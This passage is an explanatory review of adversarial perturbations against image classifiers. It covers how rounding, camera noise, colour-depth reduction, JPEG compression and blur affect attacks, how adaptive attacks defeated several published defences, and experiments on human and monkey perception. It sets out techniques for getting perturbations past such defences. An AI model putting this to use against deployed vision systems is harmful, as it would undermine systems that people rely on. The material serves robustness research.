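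Rounding also works so well here because these attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds, so they stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can push the picture back. In one of the paper's examples, the attack needed a root-mean-square change of nearly ten steps to make an adversarially trained network classify a photograph of a baseball as a golf ball. Rounding then moved each value by at most half a step, which was enough to restore the label "baseball".

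An attacker who expects the rounding can avoid most of this loss. Each fractional value lies between two whole numbers, and the attacker can choose whichever keeps the model wrong. Bonnet and colleagues used the model's gradient to make that choice and preserved nearly all the attacks' success. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, gradient-sign perturbations with a root-mean-square change of half a step or less succeeded on more than 90% of the pictures. A file can hold a half-step perturbation if a quarter of the values move by one step and the rest stay the same.

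### Is one step enough?

Carlini and Wagner had already accounted for rounding. Their attack searched among fractional values and then rounded the result. If rounding spoiled the attack, a second search changed one value at a time until the attack worked again, and this second search never failed. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked after rounding.

The attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs tested, each of which the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. The largest change to any value in a photograph averaged 0.004 of the range (about 1 step) when any wrong label would do, 0.006 (about 1.5 steps) when the attack had to produce a randomly chosen label, and 0.01 (about 2.5 steps) when it had to produce the hardest of 100 labels. The paper claims that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any desired label, but the averages support this only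 for an arbitrary wrong label. Many chosen labels needed a change of at least two steps somewhere in the picture.

A one-step change also differs slightly from flipping the lowest bit. Flipping that bit turns 120 into 121 and 121 into 120, so each value can move in only one direction. An attacker limited to such flips could move about half the values the right way and would have to leave the rest unchanged. In the worked example, where moving every value by one step shifted the weighted sum by 5.9, these flips would shift it by about 3.

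Resizing can let an attacker change a model's input by less than one step, even though the image file stores only whole steps. If software shrinks a large photograph by averaging patches of 240 pixels, changing one pixel in a patch by one step changes the corresponding input value by 1/240 of a step.

### What a camera does with less than a step

A camera also rounds, but the light reaching its sensor varies continuously. Before rounding, one pixel might have a value of 120.1 and its neighbour 120.4. If a change in the scene adds 0.25 to both, the first becomes 120.35, which the camera still records as 120. The second becomes 120.65, which the camera records as 121, a full step higher than before.

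To find the average effect, let q be the size of a step and δ a change smaller than q. The points at which rounding switches from one recorded value to the next lie q apart. A change of δ carries a value across such a point only if the value started within |δ| of it, on the near side. If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between two steps, then

probability that the recorded value changes = |δ|/q.

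When the recorded value does change, it changes by q in the direction of δ, so the average recorded change is (|δ|/q) × q = |δ| in that direction. Rounding makes the change uneven but does not reduce its average size.

A model that adds up many values responds to that average. In the worked example, a quarter-step change that lines up with all 150,528 weights shifts the sum by a quarter of 5.9, or about 1.48. Chance decides which values the camera records differently, but this matters very little. Each recorded change has a standard deviation of √(¼ × ¾), or 0.43 steps, so the total varies by only

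0.01 × (0.43/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.007.

The shift is more than 200 times that spread. In an 8-bit file, ordinary rounding would have completely removed a quarter-step change to every value.

Engineers call this principle dithering. They add noise to a signal before rounding it so that averages keep detail finer than one step, much as a 6-bit panel mixes neighbouring levels to show the ones between them. A camera's own noise has the same effect. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a step, the density of values between two steps is uniform to within about 1.5%, so the formula holds almost exactly. The formula fails on a uniform, noiseless surface, where every pixel has the same fractional value and either all of them cross the rounding threshold or none do.

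A camera's limited precision therefore does not block a perturbation placed in the scene. The attacker has more difficulty getting the pattern's positive and negative changes onto the right pixels, because the lens blurs neighbouring points together and a small misalignment shifts the pattern across the sensor.

### Printed and photographed pictures

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested how much of a perturbation survives being printed and photographed. They printed original and perturbed photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and ran the cropped pictures through Inception v3. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive, and they deliberately controlled the lighting, angle and distance only loosely.

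For one set of tests, they chose pictures that the network classified correctly in the original version and misclassified, with at least 80% confidence, in the perturbed version. Accuracy before printing was therefore 100% on the originals and 0% on the perturbed copies. The table shows accuracy on photographs of the prints. The basic iterative attack repeats the gradient-sign method in small steps. The least-likely-class attack also takes small steps, but uses them to push the picture towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability.

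| Attack | ε in steps | Photographed originals | Photographed perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 2 | 88.9% | 49.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 16 | 81.8% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 95.8% | 87.5% |

At two steps, the plain gradient-sign perturbation still lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points, while the least-likely-class perturbation no longer had any effect. The attack that works best on a digital file can therefore work worst after the image is printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing disturb more easily.

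They also used a computer to apply one transformation at a time to images with perturbations of 16 steps. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative perturbations. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative ones, but never all of them. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because later attackers could account for the camera when designing perturbations. It also doesn't test the dithering argument directly, since even its smallest perturbation was two steps.

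### Fewer levels of colour

An image with 256 levels per channel can record a one-step change, so a defender might use fewer levels. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) argues that ordinary colour depths contain detail irrelevant to classification, so reducing them should limit an attacker's options without harming the classifier's accuracy. At 3 bits per channel, the eight remaining levels are about 36 of the original steps apart, and rounding removes most one-step changes.

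The dithering calculation shows why rounding to coarse levels gives limited protection. In a picture with plenty of texture, about one value in 36 lies close enough to a threshold for a one-step change to push it across. That value then moves by 36 steps, so the average change is still one step. In the worked example, the sum still shifts by 5.9, with a spread of about 0.09. Coarse levels give more protection in smooth areas, where few values may lie near a threshold, and they may also disrupt the more complicated computation of a real network.

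Reducing colour depth or smoothing the picture works well against attackers who don't know about the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, describes earlier tests against such attackers, in which these methods restored the correct label for 84% to 100% of adversarial examples. A detector that compared the network's outputs for the original and simplified pictures was 99.74% accurate. When He and colleagues repeated the tests with attackers who knew about the defence, they fooled classifiers with 3-bit colour on every CIFAR-10 picture they tried.

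The defence did force the attack to make larger changes. The average L2 norm needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.214 to 0.945, which is a root-mean-square change of about 4.3 steps instead of 1. He and colleagues call the larger change imperceptible too, but they report no test with observers. At four steps, more than half the answers in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment identified the change, although their pictures were larger. Coarser colour may therefore help by forcing the attacker to make changes large enough for people to begin to notice. However, the search made no special use of the points where rounding switches levels, so a better search might need a smaller change.

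### Why early tests were too optimistic

A graph of rounded values against original values is a staircase. Its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so an attack that relies on the gradient has no direction to follow. The attack fails, which makes the model appear robust. But overall the steps follow a straight line, as the dithering calculation also shows, and an attack can use the slope of that line instead.

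*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used this idea against several defences that simplify or transform the input. For randomised defences, such as resizing each picture by an unpredictable amount, it averaged the gradient over many random choices. The attacker in these tests knew the model and the defence but couldn't predict those choices.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under tailored attacks |
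|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

The five input transformations come from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017): cropping and rescaling, reduction to 3 bits, JPEG compression, dropping pixels at random and filling them in, and replacing small patches with patches from clean images. The tailored attacks were also small. The study's text gives their root-mean-square size as 0.05 of the range, but its table gives 0.005, which fits the other measure it reports. If the table is right, the attacks' root-mean-square size was about 1.3 steps.

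Thermometer encoding is meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. On its own, it added no measurable robustness. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy under the same limit. The study suggests that the encoding obstructed the search for strong attacks, so the network trained against attacks that were too weak.

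### Rounding inside the network

Many devices run networks whose internal numbers have only a few bits, because this saves memory and computation. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that when such networks were attacked with the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, the extra rounding amplified small errors between layers instead of removing them.

| Bits per internal value | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack, error growth limited |
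|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

At 5 bits, the network was almost as accurate as before on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy under attack fell by 9 points because the error grows from layer to layer. A perturbation is tiny compared with the picture, but each layer can enlarge the difference it causes in the network's internal values. If ten layers each doubled that difference, it would grow 1,024-fold. By the later layers, it is often large enough to push values to another rounding level, and rounding then makes it larger still.

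In a test on the first layer of a network, 3-bit rounding shrank the difference when the picture had changed by only a step or two, but enlarged it when the change was larger than three steps. Rounding can enlarge a difference even when it preserves the average. For example, if a quarter-step change in every value becomes a full step in one value out of four, the average stays the same but the root-mean-square size doubles.

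The paper's remedy is to limit how much each layer can enlarge a difference, a factor called the layer's Lipschitz constant. A penalty during training keeps this factor near 1, so the error stays small enough for rounding to remove some of it. The last column of the table shows the result with the strongest penalty listed. Most of the gain comes from the penalty and is already present at full precision, since rounding adds less than 3 points.

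These percentages are useful for comparing the networks, but they overstate robustness because the attack takes only one step. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks drop to about 0% accuracy under stronger, eight-step attacks. The researchers also checked for misleading gradients by transferring perturbations from a separately trained network. Low-precision networks were again weaker unless training had limited the error growth.

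### JPEG compression and blur

JPEG compression seems better suited than plain rounding to removing a perturbation because its design follows human vision. It divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the finest ones, which people see least well. This removes much of a pixel-scale perturbation along with other fine detail.

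But the lost detail may have mattered to the model. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses compression as an attack. It adjusts how coarsely to round each wave pattern until the classifier makes a mistake. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, it caused an error in 98.6% of cases at the mildest setting and in all of them at the strongest. At the strongest setting the files were about 36% smaller on average, so the altered pictures contained less information. Because the attack adds no noise, defences that remove noise did little against it.

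Duan and colleagues judged visibility with LPIPS, a learned measure of similarity, so their results don't establish that people would miss the changes, but they do show that a picture with less fine detail isn't automatically safer for a model. JPEG compression can still help in particular cases. In the 2026 experiments on image size by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except the largest size of AI-generated images, where a CLIP-based model that received JPEG-compressed input did best.

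Blur has a more predictable effect on a weighted sum. Suppose a program replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with its average, and each weight is randomly +0.01 or −0.01. Changes of opposite sign within a block cancel, so the attacker has to change all four pixels in the same direction. The largest shift in the sum from one-step changes falls from 5.9 to about 2.2. The pattern also becomes twice as coarse, so a person can detect it at about an eighth of the contrast, as with the stripes enlarged to twice their size. In this example, the blur reduces the attacker's concealment more than it reduces the effect on the sum.

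Warren He and colleagues tested median filters, which replace each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and found that they did not make trained networks harder to fool with attacks tailored to the filter. With a 2×2 filter on CIFAR-10, these attacks needed an L2 norm of 0.205, slightly less than the 0.214 needed without it. On handwritten digits, a 5×5 filter made the attack much easier, lowering the average norm from 1.38 to 0.61. Smoothing removes part of what the network uses to recognise the digit as well as part of the perturbation.

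### Imitating the eye

People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze and take in a scene through a series of glances. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* imitated this in 2015 by running a network on a selected region of the image. The reasoning was that networks learn to recognise an object at different sizes and positions, but a perturbation has to line up exactly with the network's weights. Cropping and rescaling should therefore weaken the perturbation while leaving the object recognisable.

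The paper reported that accuracy returned almost to its normal level, even when the attacker had prepared for one choice of region, because the defender could switch to another. That protection depends on the attacker preparing for too few choices. In 2018, attackers overcame a similar protection, random resizing and padding, by preparing for the whole range of choices at once.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) developed a more elaborate version in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They note that the eye constantly makes tiny movements, which shift the image on the retina by at least the width of the finest detail it can resolve, and propose that this makes vision more robust. Their classifier receives four copies of each CIFAR picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, each with random noise and small random changes of position, contrast and colour.

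The classifier also combines predictions from many of its layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car may leave earlier layers still classifying it as a dog. It adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that one or two layers with badly wrong scores can't determine the answer alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, the classifier's robust accuracy at eight steps was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes. The first figure was comparable with the top three models on RobustBench at the time, and the second was higher than any of them.

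The researchers who first tried to check these results reported that the defence kept almost no accuracy, but their program mistakenly restarted the attack from an already perturbed picture without counting the earlier changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that repeated rounds could move a value by as much as 160 steps instead of eight. The researchers acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected evaluation.

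In the corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with its creators' public code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Attacks designed for this defence reduced those figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. The tests used only 100 images from each dataset, but the drop is far larger than the resulting uncertainty.

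Random changes to the input and the rule for combining layers had both hidden the useful gradient. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy that averaged the layers' scores instead, the perturbations often fooled the real defence too. They also built a version in which every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time. They say the defence combined several earlier ideas that had not worked as defences, including "biologically-inspired" visual processing.

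The remaining 11% on CIFAR-10 is better than the 0% of an ordinary network, but far below the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with adversarial training. Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses more layers. Zhang and colleagues did not test that version, so their figures don't measure its robustness.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack on such a model should count as a failure. In a lecture, he showed two pictures that had fooled the stronger version within the eight-step limit. The model had classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, gave the same wrong answers. Two selected low-resolution pictures can't show how often this happens, but the result fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some attacked pictures no longer match their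 labels.

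## Can perturbations that look like noise affect people's judgements?

Most of the audience at Fort's lecture misnamed two pictures that an attack had changed by no more than eight steps. Fort had selected those pictures, and they were very small. Other researchers have looked for the same effect in ordinary photographs under controlled conditions, and their results depend on the task. Someone may notice speckle in a photograph of a dog and still call it a dog. Someone else may see no speckle, but when asked which of two nearly identical copies looks more like a cat, they may choose the one with the model's higher "cat" score slightly more often than chance. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether people notice a change, name the object differently or lean towards an answer.

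### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations affect how people label images, in conditions that made mistakes likely. Thirty-eight people saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed immediately by high-contrast random patterns that limited further processing of the image. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake". The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also added a layer that blurred the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, to steer the attack towards detail that people can see.

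People made more mistakes on the perturbed photographs than on the originals. Any strong noise makes a briefly glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. A flipped perturbation has the same strength, fineness and colours, but it no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of the images. People also made fewer mistakes with the flipped version, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to a later analysis of the same data, so the amount and texture of the noise can't explain all the errors.

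The control doesn't rule out that the upright perturbations hid useful parts of the picture, such as the outline of an ear. To address this, the researchers also took photographs that showed neither option, such as one of an aeroplane, and perturbed them towards one of the two, this time by 40 steps. Covering parts of an aeroplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, yet people chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The preference was reliable among the quickest answers but not among the slowest.

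All of these changes were visible, but the participants didn't have time to examine them. The photographs were 14 degrees wide, so if they were 256 pixels across, the viewer saw only about 18 pixels per degree. Even the finest speckle was coarse enough to see easily, and 32 steps is a large change.

### Unlimited time, two copies

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their first experiment is the one Elsayed and colleagues had already published, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence about brief viewing. The 2023 paper adds an untimed version of the cat and dog task, in which people made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may have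 come from perturbations covering important parts of the image.

The stronger evidence comes from three online experiments with changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. In each trial, two perturbed copies of one photograph stayed on the screen until the participant chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat. Both copies showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose between them just by recognising it.

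| Experiment | Photograph | The two copies | Participants | Bias towards the models' choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | Perturbed to be more cat-like or less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Something else | Perturbed towards "cat", or with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

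Averaged over the four strengths, people chose the copy the models predicted in about 53% to 57% of trials, a bias of about 3 to 7 percentage points over the 50% expected from guessing. The bias grew with the size of the change, but it was already statistically reliable at two steps in all three experiments. In Experiment 4, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time at two steps, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

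Each experiment has a weakness that another avoids. In Experiment 2, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. Experiment 3 compares perturbations with the same statistics, but people judged the upright ones to be more distorted than the mirrored ones. A further test indicated that this difference didn't explain their choices. Experiment 4 avoids both problems, because people gave different answers about the same two copies depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. However, its questions were close to nonsense, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat, and participants may have interpreted them in different ways.

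The two-step result doesn't show that people were influenced by something they couldn't see. People in Redgrave and Czajka's survey were poor at detecting two-step changes, but they saw one picture at a time. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, people could compare two copies for as long as they liked. The perturbations in that experiment were also designed to keep working when the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted, which probably favours coarser patterns that are easier to see than pixel-sized speckle.

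### What a bias of two points means

We would expect a score of 52% if the perturbation decided the answer in 4% of trials and people guessed in the rest. This score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07, compared with 0.95 for the usual threshold of 75% correct.

Such a small effect shows up only in a large group. Each participant completed 96 trials, not counting attention checks. If these were divided equally among the four strengths, each person made 24 choices at two steps, and luck alone would typically move a score by 10 points either way. Together, the 389 people in Experiment 4 made more than 9,000 such choices, which reduces the effect of luck to about half a point. A repeat of the experiment would probably find the bias again, but it would be very hard to detect in any one person.

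This result also doesn't mean that anyone saw a cat, because participants had to choose a copy even if neither looked at all like one. When people labelled single perturbed pictures, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. The untimed experiments measured a slight difference in resemblance, and people still saw the same object.

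Perturbations that look like noise may contain faint traces of shape that people respond to when nothing else helps them choose. In a further experiment at 16 steps, Veerabadran and colleagues paired perturbations from convolutional networks with ones from vision transformers. The 396 participants preferred the transformers' version, by 10 to 13 percentage points over an even split. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

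### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Zhou and Firestone instead told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. The pictures, most of which were not faintly altered photographs, included abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, handwritten digits with visibly altered pixels, and photographs with a patch of noise in one corner.

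In the first of eight experiments, participants saw 48 abstract patterns and, for each, chose between the machine's label and one taken at random from the other patterns. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time. In two later experiments, participants chose from all 48 labels, and about 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to a machine's mistakes than most people had assumed.

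In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and objected to that measure of agreement. Someone guessing among 48 labels will match the machine on one pattern out of 48 on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. They calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have appeared to agree with the machine. The average participant matched it on about 10% of the patterns, or nearly five out of 48, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. Agreement was low, but clearly better than guessing.

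People's agreement with the machine's labels also depended on the wrong options they were given. The machine labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only option that suggests anything orange and glowing. Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", and made similar replacements for nine other patterns. Agreement fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. They also tested patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. With similarly plausible alternatives, people chose the networks' label less often than chance.

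The reply is convincing about how much people and machines agree. People can often tell which of a few labels suits a strange pattern, but they may need only a colour or curve that the pattern shares with the labelled object. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 999 alternatives available. Dujmović and colleagues chose the tempting alternatives by their own judgement, so 28.5% isn't a general estimate of agreement either.

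Neither paper tested perturbations like the panda's. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture, even if given only two options. They attribute this to the limits of eyesight and screens, and say that such perturbations are often too small to change any pixel on a monitor. That is true of changes that rounding removes, but a screen normally shows a one-step change. Dujmović and colleagues argue that poor acuity can't be the main reason people and machines differ, because networks also fail when an object is visibly turned or recoloured.

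### Perturbations from adversarially trained models

The experiments so far mostly used perturbations from networks trained in the ordinary way. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories.

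Perturbations from the ordinary network with an L2 norm of 30 had almost no effect on people's answers. At the same norm, perturbations from a network trained to resist changes with a norm of up to 3 made people choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time. Random guessing among nine categories would produce a different category 89% of the time, so people could barely recognise the original animal, but the result doesn't show that they saw a particular new one.

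In a second test, people picked the perturbation's target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same norm, had no such effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference in follow-up tests, so the results don't depend on a very brief glimpse.

This changes what people see, far beyond a bias of a few points. But a norm of 30 is a fairly large change by the standards of eyesight. In these 224×224-pixel pictures, it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 30/388 of the range, or about 20 steps. People can detect most perturbations of 16 steps, and these were larger on average. The norm is still small beside the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which Gaziv and colleagues put at about 130, and random noise with a norm of 30 doesn't stop people recognising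 the object. The perturbations also don't look like noise, because the adversarially trained network adds recognisable features of the target animal.

It is debatable whether such a picture should keep its original label. Tramèr and colleagues had pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch, a change with a norm of only 19. The experiment shows that the source of a perturbation can matter more than its size. Given the doubt about the label, it doesn't show that people share the weakness of ordinary networks, which fail at a single step. Elsayed and colleagues used a higher limit, 32 steps, and had to show the images only briefly to raise people's error rate by a few points.

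Some vision scientists take the result as a sign that adversarially trained networks see much as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) limits that conclusion. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

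Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another of the networks. The overall average had to be 50% because the two networks being compared always gave opposite answers. One network could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous.

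Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often. The pictures weren't small changes to photographs, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that perturbations from robust networks can alter what people see. But it shows that the same networks can differ sharply from people on other kinds of images.

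### Neurons that respond to changes people miss

Recordings from monkeys show effects at much smaller norms. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They couldn't compute a gradient through a monkey's brain, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings, used it to design perturbations, showed the monkey the perturbed images and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this cycle over six days.

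Neural sites responded to perturbations with an L2 norm of just 1, a root-mean-square change of about 0.66 steps on a 224×224 picture. Relative to their normal range of activity, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons may be more sensitive than this, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of them.

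Many neurons in this area respond more to some categories than to others. At a norm of about 4, or 2.6 steps, a perturbed picture from a site's least preferred category drew as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred category. At a norm of 10, the response was stronger, averaging 310 nerve impulses a second compared with 216 for the most preferred category. To the researchers, the perturbed pictures usually didn't look like the most preferred category.

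Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the perturbations. Fifty people saw two pictures in succession, each for a tenth of a second with a grey screen between them, and said whether the pictures were identical. Half the pairs were identical, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. At a norm of 1, accuracy was 51%. The same people were right 97.4% of the time when the two pictures were different photographs, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

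Some monkey neurons can therefore respond to changes that people can barely detect in a quick comparison. People might notice these changes if they had more time, or if one picture switched directly to the other. The 51% figure applies only to changes with a norm of 1, not to the larger ones that reversed a site's preferences.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues made the control more selective in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025). They recorded from small groups of neural sites in three monkeys and designed perturbations to raise activity at one chosen site without changing it at neighbouring sites. In one set of tests, activity at the targeted sites rose by 3.5 to 5.4 times its normal variation, while activity at the others changed little on average. Their model predicted that no fixed pattern would work on every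 picture, so each picture needed its own perturbation. They judged the changes nearly imperceptible by visual inspection. They measured only neural activity and did not test what the monkeys took the pictures to show.

The choice of model seems to matter for the brain as well as for people's answers. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, built models that predict activity in human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks predicted existing brain scans about equally well. A perturbation with a norm of 5, about 3.3 steps, could completely change the prediction of a model based on an ordinary network, but it often had little effect on other models. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks carried over better to other models and changed the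 image in meaningful ways. The study included no new brain recordings, so it doesn't show whether a real brain would respond as the models predict.

It is puzzling that people's answers are so stable if neurons this close to recognition are so sensitive. Guo and colleagues suggest that human recognition may be less robust than it appears, or that the brain corrects the errors, either by combining the responses of many neurons or in a later area. The later experiment with nine animal categories gives some support to the first idea, but its perturbations were three to thirty times as large as these norms. A person's answer also depends on many neurons, and a perturbation designed to excite one site may not push the others towards the same wrong category.
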